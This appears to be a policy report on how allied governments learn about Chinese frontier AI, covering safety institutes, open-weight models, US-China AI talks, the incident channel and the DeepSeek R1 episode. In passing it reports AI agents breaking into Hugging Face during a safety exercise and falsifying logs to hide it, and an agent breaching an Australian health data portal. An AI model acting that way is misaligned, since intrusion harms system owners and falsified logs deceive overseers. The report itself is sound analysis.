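# How Western and allied governments learn about Chinese frontier AI progress

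## What governments want to know about Chinese AI, and where they can look

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, and other governments have to find out from outside what these models can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Britain, Japan, Australia and other American allies are dependent states, and they see far more of American AI than of Chinese AI.

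An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have one. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) employs roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Major developers give it their models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, giving UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), deep access to their systems to probe the safeguards. Singapore is at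 an earlier stage, having signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026 to explore ways of getting access, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

Washington can interrupt all of this. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked for a US review first. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models after all, but he told reporters that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

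No allied government appears to have even that much with Chinese developers, and no comparable agreement seems to have become public by late November 2026. A confidential one is conceivable, since Narayan told Parliament that the British government declines to give a "running commentary" on the models it tests, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Chinese developers

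How much outsiders can learn about a model depends first on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, although its training data and code may stay private. A hosted model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders use it by sending requests.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model shook stock markets. Its current model, V4.1-Flash, is open-weight. In the second week of November 2026, it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

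Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The upgrade was at first available only as a hosted service. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

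Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched its open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The fourth company, the e-commerce group Alibaba, makes Qwen, the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models. But when Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November, it offered the model only as a hosted service and promised to release smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

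The usual measure of how far such models trail the leading ones is capability lag, which is how much later they reach the same level of performance. On cyber tasks, for example, the AI Security Institute puts two recent Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

### Five things a government may want to know

Cyber defenders most urgently need to know what released models can do, because attackers get them at the same time as everyone else. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Governments also need to know what models can do when deciding which to buy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could supply its two most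 advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in those, so an allied ministry may be considering a Chinese model for its own use while defending against attackers who use the same model.

Released models don't fully show what a company's unreleased models can do, and Moonshot has provided a rare measurement of the difference. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's own figures from its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. A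 government that knows only about released models learns of a new ability on the day that attackers get it. Ministers who are considering whether to regulate their own developers, or ask them to slow down, also want to know how close the Chinese companies are, and part of the answer depends on models that no outsider has run.

Computing power comes next, and export controls depend on it most directly. These American and allied rules restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. To judge whether they work, a government needs to know how many chips a developer has, what kind they are, and how much training compute it can use (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations). There is little public evidence. Alibaba's chief executive told investors on 19 November 2026 that the next Qwen was already training on the company's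 own chips, but OhmyNews notes that Alibaba has disclosed neither the scale nor the performance. The controls have lost much of their effect on Alibaba if most of the training runs on those chips, but not if this is only a trial on a small cluster. Smuggling makes chips even harder to count because, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow.

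Governments can learn little from chip counts without some knowledge of how the developers train their models. A Chinese model's abilities might come from better methods, more chips than outsiders suspect, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The right policy depends on the explanation. Tighter chip controls would help against hidden chips but do little about distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, says Washington may have to treat "the outputs of frontier AI as a form of technology transfer". Neither policy would address the cause if the abilities come from better methods.

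The last of the five is safeguards, meaning what a developer does to make its model refuse harmful requests and what it tests before release. A procurement office needs to know this before it lets a model handle public data, and a regulator needs it to decide what to require of companies that build products on Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results came out at or before launch. The count measures disclosure and does not establish how safe the models are, since developers may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

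### Seven places to look

Papers are the easiest source to obtain. Developers publish technical reports, which describe how they built a model and how it scored, along with blog posts and research articles. In principle these can show training methods, which are hard to recover from a finished model, but the developer decides what to include. Moonshot announced that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody outside the company had checked the figures at launch. Alibaba disclosed less, releasing a preview of Qwen4-Max without a parameter count or any benchmark scores, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

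Open weights let a government check such claims for itself. The developer decides whether to release them, but nobody controls them afterwards. Testers can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, without the developer watching, and can try to strip out its safeguards. A state can obtain the hardware because, as Barnett notes, a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios. The model completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A government cannot learn from the weights what the training cost, which chips were used or what the developer has held back.

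Hosted access lets governments test a model as its developer serves it, and it is the only access available for Qwen4-Max. The developer can log every request, change the model between tests, or close the account. Security agencies also have reason not to send their most revealing questions to a Chinese company's server, so they are least likely to run their most sensitive tests this way.

Legal demands get information from companies rather than from their models. A privacy regulator can require a company that serves residents of its jurisdiction to explain what data it collects and where the data goes, and can threaten a fine or a ban. The regulator chooses the questions but relies on the company's own answers. The law usually covers personal data, not chips or training runs, and a company with no service or office in the country has little reason to reply.

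Official contacts can show what Chinese officials and scientists worry about and which rules they are preparing, but Beijing decides who attends and what they may discuss. The Independent reported that ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed in Seoul in May 2024 that their safety institutes would share research, including details of models they had studied. China has since presented its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of several existing institutions, according to a note that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, added to its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

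Intelligence is the only source that could, in principle, reach unreleased models, hidden chips and secret state programmes. The agency that collects it decides which allies and ministries see it, and the public sees very little. On 30 September 2026 Britain's MI5 issued an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it accused of "very strong ties" to China's main spy agency. The alert did not mention Z.ai, but journalists then found a link in a public record. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* describes a 78-page project report, found on a Chinese government website, which showed that the institute had co-funded research by four of Z.ai's founders. It is unclear what the founders knew about the institute, and the Chinese embassy in London called MI5's allegations baseless.

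Allies rely most on American assessments. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. American companies do the same, but have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for instance, said that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted model, Mythos. An ally can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test on it, but testing Mythos requires the consent of Anthropic and perhaps of the White House. Because a capability lag is a difference between two models, an ally that loses access to American models also loses much of its ability to tell how far behind the Chinese ones are. Allies can pool what they have, but this doesn't give them access to a model that none of them holds. Australia and Britain have agreed to share information on emerging AI capabilities,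 according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

### Four questions and three kinds of surprise

These sources have very different strengths. Four questions can be used to compare them across the cases since 2023: what the source showed, who had it (the public, one government or a company), how late it came, and what it could not show even to a careful reader. Lateness needs a fixed starting point because it can be measured from the day a developer finished a model, from its first hosted release or from the release of its weights. K3.1 Pro's hosted release and the release of its weights were less than two weeks apart. The full Qwen4-Max has had its first hosted release, but Alibaba has promised weights only for smaller versions.

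When a Chinese model catches a government off guard, there are three possible explanations. The first is that the information was not available to the government at all, as with a model that has never left its developer's servers. Only more or different collection can fix that.

Information can also be available without reaching the people who make decisions. The funding report on Z.ai's founders was publicly available on an official website, but the press did not report on it until 2026. It is unknown whether anyone in government had read it. Staff who read Chinese and whose advice ministers listen to would help here.

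Another possibility is that the information arrived and somebody misjudged it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With web search and code execution, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6, according to OhmyNews. A minister who saw only one pair of scores would conclude either that DeepSeek was far behind or that it had caught up, depending on which pair the briefing included.

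## Official contacts with China, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to Shenzhen in 2026

Official contacts let allied officials ask Chinese officials about AI in person. Few have taken place since 2023, and most of the recent ones have involved only the United States and China.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited China. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, and Alibaba and Tencent also sent representatives. On the first day China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

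The British hosts learned from this that Beijing would publicly endorse the concern, but they learned nothing about any Chinese model. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. Neither China nor any Chinese company joined that agreement. From the start, then, China took part in the general discussion of risk but not in the testing that would have let outsiders examine its models.

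The United States next tried talking to China directly. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement or cooperation project. In its own account, the American side called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side also described the tone politely, but said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include the export controls on chips.

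The makeup of the two delegations suggests why Americans who had hoped to learn about Chinese AI from the talks had reason to be disappointed. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, which know far more about the developers, attended in support. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risk, but Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks.

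One result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check this statement of policy, and it contains no information about what Chinese models can do.

A week after Geneva, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, although MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them. Allied governments would have learned something new about safeguards from Zhipu's framework, but the company did not publish one by the deadline.

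The wording of the commitments also limited what allied governments could expect. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but should share them with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Zhipu is a Chinese company, so even if it had kept every promise, its most revealing material might have gone only to Chinese officials.

### The institutes' network and its Chinese counterpart

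The Seoul agreement on cooperation between safety institutes led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formally established in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare test methods and run joint exercises, which makes one member's results easier for the others to use. China is not a member, and when the network began, Beijing had no body that it presented as its own safety institute.

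Around the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese academics and former officials introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University. The association has no laboratory of its own comparable to UK AISI. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

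CnAISDA's members are serious institutions, and some of them test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the results of risk tests on a range of models, including Chinese ones. But a network is a weaker partner than a single state testing body. An ally that signs an agreement with UK AISI deals with one organisation that has its own staff, its own test results and a minister who answers for it. Each CnAISDA member keeps its own staff, data and superiors, so a promise by the association would not by itself oblige any of them to hand anything over. Some members also build models (the Shanghai laboratory makes the Intern family), which is awkward for a body that might have to report unfavourable results for a Chinese model.

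CnAISDA also lacks the power to demand a model before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, comes closest to having that power. It requires companies to file public chatbots with it and assess their security before launch. Much of that assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, but the regulator would still learn more from it about an upcoming product than an allied institute could learn from CnAISDA.

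No working link seems to be public between CnAISDA and the British, EU, Japanese, Korean or Singaporean institutes. None of them has announced a memorandum with it, a shared test, an exchange of unpublished results, or early access to a Chinese developer's models. Singapore has come closest to forming a link. In April 2025 it hosted a conference on research priorities in AI safety, where scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences met staff of the leading American companies. They agreed on a list of problems that deserve research, but Singapore's institute did not get a model to test as a result. The joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was a collaboration between two allies, Britain and the United States.

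### Scientists outside government

Scientists have met more often and less formally than officials. In July and October 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in Britain in October 2023, has brought together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

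Chinese scientists at such a meeting can say which risks their colleagues take seriously, how they test for them and whether officials in Beijing would consider an idea. They usually don't work for a company with unreleased models or internal test scores, and couldn't hand these over if they did. No participant can make commitments for a government. Ministries that did not attend hear about the discussion second-hand, often without being told who said what, and Chinese limits on researchers' travel can narrow the group further.

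Public writing by Chinese experts was a decent guide to the official agenda in 2026. On 12 May, just before Trump flew to Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argued that a sweeping US-China framework was unrealistic. She proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The newsletter aisafetychina translated and summarised her views that month in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By November both proposals were on the official agenda. Washington put them forward, at least in public, so this doesn't prove that Xiao influenced either government. But an allied official who read the newsletter in May would have had a fair idea of what Beijing might accept.

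### From Beijing to Manhattan

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement contained no agenda. According to aisafetychina, the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since Geneva, two years earlier.

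The White House had not yet formally announced the talks, and most of the detail came from American television. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This goal is awkward for China because its leading developers release open-weight models, which criminals can also download. A serious agreement would have to deal with those releases, and neither government has said how.

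Trump told Fox News that America was leading "by a lot" and that Xi had been very surprised by American progress. An ally should be careful with this because it is one leader's account of a private dinner conversation, given to a domestic audience during a contest he says he intends to win. Bessent also called the Chinese "substantially behind us", but neither man cited a test. An ally can learn from both remarks what Washington believes, or wants others to believe, about Chinese capabilities.

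Bessent had suggested in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but AI next came up publicly between the two governments about four months later, during a trade negotiation. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

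Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject that Beijing most wanted to reopen. This also kept the talks away from how much computing power Chinese developers have, the question on which allies have the least evidence. Stanciuc also cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans intended to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. That would have gone further than an alert between governments, because the laboratories know how their systems behave before release. Neither government has since announced such an exchange.

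Xi arrived in Washington days later, and at the end of his visit the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless, but it shows why a ministry that depends on public statements needs to read both countries' versions.

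### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. The exchange on testing comes closer than anything else in the 2026 talks to what allied institutes want to know, but it concerns practices, and Bessent did not promise test results or access to models.

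Such an exchange could still be useful, although American testers would not learn from it how a Chinese laboratory's next model had scored. If they knew how the laboratory checks whether a model can help to make a weapon, they could judge how far to trust a reassuring test result. They would also learn which dangers the laboratory doesn't test for.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times'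 *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

Bessent gave the most specific news, again on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer, since it doesn't mention the military. An allied defence ministry therefore has an American minister's spoken summary but no text, and cannot tell which decisions the leaders meant or whether Beijing would describe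 the agreement the same way.

In the same interview, Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, and was "probably many years behind". This is directly relevant to China's computing power. He had just returned from meeting the Chinese leadership, but he did not say that he had learned it there, and he was defending American chip policy at the time.

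### Has the dialogue met?

Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong told reporters on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their recent trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This fits the statements at the end of Xi's visit, when the White House promised the "next exchange" by November and Xinhua announced the "next round" for the same month. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, described the November talks as the first.

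The two versions may refer to different things. The Commerce Ministry was talking about a session within the trade talks, while a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke on 28 September of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Beijing has not explained publicly how the two relate or which ministry is in charge. This matters because trade negotiators are no more likely than the North America specialists at Geneva to know how a Chinese laboratory tests its models.

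By late November neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Officials may count Trump and Xi's discussion of AI in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met privately. But China's Commerce Ministry announced other meetings that month that came out of the same summits. The new trade council met by video on 13 November (Global Times, *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*), and its agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (Global Times, *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*). Since Beijing publicised a meeting about farm products, its silence about an AI session is a modest reason to think that none took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at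 the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would send an alert, and about what

The incident channel is even less defined. The White House gave no starting date, and it is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government has named the people who would staff it.

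For now, the best descriptions of what would trigger the channel are guesses by specialists VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for example if an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack and a hospital had to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Bessent's original threshold, a national security event, could cover all of these or almost none, depending on who applies it.

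Triolo also points out that a government can only report what it knows, so each would first need a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the channel to need technical staff, who might work in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious candidate in the United States, but China has no single equivalent. A hotline needs one office that can quickly find out what happened inside a company, and CnAISDA, an association of research institutions, is not built for that.

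### What an alert could reveal

Supporters of the channel think that two rivals that will not discuss their best models may still warn each other when something goes wrong, and that handling a few alerts honestly may make it easier for officials to exchange test methods later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the present relationship can support much more than the two sides agreed in September. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA. Some Chinese experts also want more than alerts. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). She also says China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United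 States alone, aisafetychina reports.

On paper, the channel covers accidents and provides no information about capabilities. Neither government has mentioned model sizes, test scores, training runs or chips in connection with it. A Chinese company could build a far stronger model than anyone expected without causing an incident. The channel would then go unused, which would be easy to mistake for good news.

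An honest alert would reveal something about the sender's AI capabilities. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Anyone who read about the incident learned something about what American agents could do. If China reported a similar accident involving a model still in development, Washington would learn that the model could break into a company's systems, and this might be the first anyone outside China had heard of the model. That gives Beijing a reason not to send the report. Both governments would be most tempted to delay the most informative reports or strip them of technical detail.

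Open-weight models leave another gap in the channel, which would help least with the danger that allied cyber defenders already face. If the hackers whom CrowdStrike caught using DeepSeek's model had downloaded it, DeepSeek would have had no logs to show the Chinese government.

Some history also counts against the trust-building argument. The Geneva talks were supposed to start a regular conversation, and both sides said they wanted to continue. Six months later they had the nuclear statement, but then the formal talks stopped for two years. Unlike the Geneva talks, the current effort has a named dialogue and a series of presidential meetings to keep it going. A session in which Chinese and American testers compared methods would be the first solid evidence that contact about accidents can lead to contact about capabilities.

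### What allies would receive

America's allies are not party to the channel, and its published terms give them no right to information from it. If China alerted the United States about a Chinese system, American officials would decide whether to tell Britain, Japan or Australia, how soon, and in how much detail.

They might well pass on an urgent warning, especially to allies they already share intelligence with. In ordinary cases, they may share less. According to VOA, Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Each extra recipient makes that harder. Beijing might also write its alerts more cautiously if it expected Washington to pass them on. After the dispute in September over UK AISI's access to new American models, Britain cannot assume that Washington will share even what American companies were willing to show.

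The events that prompted the channel had effects outside the two countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If a Chinese agent did the same, the damage would be in neither of the two countries, so a strictly bilateral channel would not oblige either government to tell Australia. The Australian government would have to find the breach itself or ask about it.

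An ally could seek its own arrangement with Beijing, or press for a wider one. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua's security centre, has suggested extending the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain and France, and then taking it to the United Nations, according to aisafetychina. Cai argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and the Foreign Ministry's Guo says that the UN should have the central role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out anything that drifts "toward global governance", according to Stan. He was objecting to international control of the technology, and a small agreement to send allies copies of serious alerts would not be international control. No government appears to have publicly proposed such an agreement.

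## The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

Formal talks on AI between Washington and Beijing had lapsed by 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Governments could learn about the model without talks, because DeepSeek put the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model online that day for anyone to download. Most of Washington and Wall Street still took a week to react. American shares then lost over $1 trillion in value as investors sold. Meyer wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) that the Trump administration seemed as unprepared as investors were.

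### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, used AI to make trading decisions. He started DeepSeek in 2023 and was fairly open about its work. In May 2024 the company released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2, at prices low enough to start a price war with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and startups such as Zhipu. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* dates V2 to June, when DeepSeek released a version for programmers.

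In July Liang told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in a long interview that he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can understand or learn tasks as a human does. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people. Advanced chips were hard to get, so his team worked on new model designs. He hired mainly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of the interview in November 2024, so officials who did not read Chinese could learn about DeepSeek's goal, staff and main constraint.

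The most telling release was R1-Lite-Preview, which DeepSeek launched on 20 November. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September, and ten weeks later DeepSeek claimed to match it on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek released no weights or paper with the preview, but outsiders could test the hosted model on their own problems.

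DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December. This time it published the weights and a technical report, which put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. R1 followed 25 days later.

| Date | Event | Time from R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and starts a price war | more than 8 months before |
| July 2024 | Liang speaks to 36Kr | about 6 months before |
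| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers R1-Lite-Preview as a hosted model | 61 days before |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3's weights and technical report | 25 days before |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and paper | same day |
| 24 January 2025 | The US Navy bans DeepSeek | 4 days after |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall; Trump comments | 7 days after |
| 28 January 2025 | The White House confirms a security review; the Pentagon starts blocking access | 8 days after |
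| 10 February 2025 | Four senators question the Pentagon | 21 days after |

### How long the reactions took

Beijing was quicker to notice DeepSeek than Western media were. Goodrich notes in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (2025) that Liang attended a State Council meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, while Western media took nearly a week to give the model much attention. The invitation presumably went out before the release, so someone in the Chinese government already thought Liang worth hearing.

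In the United States, the Navy acted first. On 24 January it told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, citing security and ethical concerns, according to *Pentago is blocking employees' access to DeepSeek’s Chinese servers* (Sultanli, 2025). The rule concerned where users' data would go, and issuing it didn't require anyone to have judged how good the model was.

Shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most advanced AI, fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January. Mok puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025) called it the worst single-day rout ever recorded. The shares rose by about 9% the next day, recovering over two-fifths of the loss. Trump described DeepSeek as a wake-up call for American industry, but also good news because companies might now spend less to get the same result.

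On 28 January, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Late that evening, the Pentagon's network agency moved to block DeepSeek's website. Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) that employees had by then been connecting their work computers to the company's Chinese servers for at least two days.

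Investors reacted to R1 seven days after its release. By then, the cost figure that alarmed them had been public for 32 days and R1-Lite-Preview for 68. V2's prices had provided evidence of cheap Chinese AI more than eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's audience grew in January, when its free chatbot rose to the top of Apple's App Store in the United States and 51 other countries, by Mok's count. A fund manager or a senator could now try the model on a phone. Until then, anyone who wanted to find out how good DeepSeek was had to read technical papers, run the models, or know somebody who did.

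### Who had noticed

Quite a few people had noticed DeepSeek before January 2025. Writing in Institutional Investor, the investment consultant Angelo Calvello counted more than ten papers that the company had published before then. DeepSeek had posted about its research on X and YouTube since October 2023. In June 2024, a Reddit user called its coding model one of the best open-source ones available. That summer, a Bloomberg columnist wrote that the model had impressed much of the technology world despite American chip restrictions, and that its developers claimed to have built it at a fraction of the usual cost. The Financial Times quoted an American AI scientist who admired its design. Two of the most widely read financial news services had thus reported the main elements of the January story about six months earlier. SemiAnalysis had also written about DeepSeek several times.

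Academics were also following DeepSeek. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence and technology at Stanford, attended a meeting at the university's AI institute a couple of weeks after the shock. She recalled in Hoover Institution's *China's AI breakthrough* (2025) that DeepSeek had not surprised any of the AI faculty, because they had followed it for a couple of years. Her interviewer, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, had been to a similar gathering in southern California, where the people from AI companies already knew about DeepSeek but she and some of the other China specialists did not. Expertise on China was evidently not enough, and the people best placed to explain the company to a minister might have been computer scientists.

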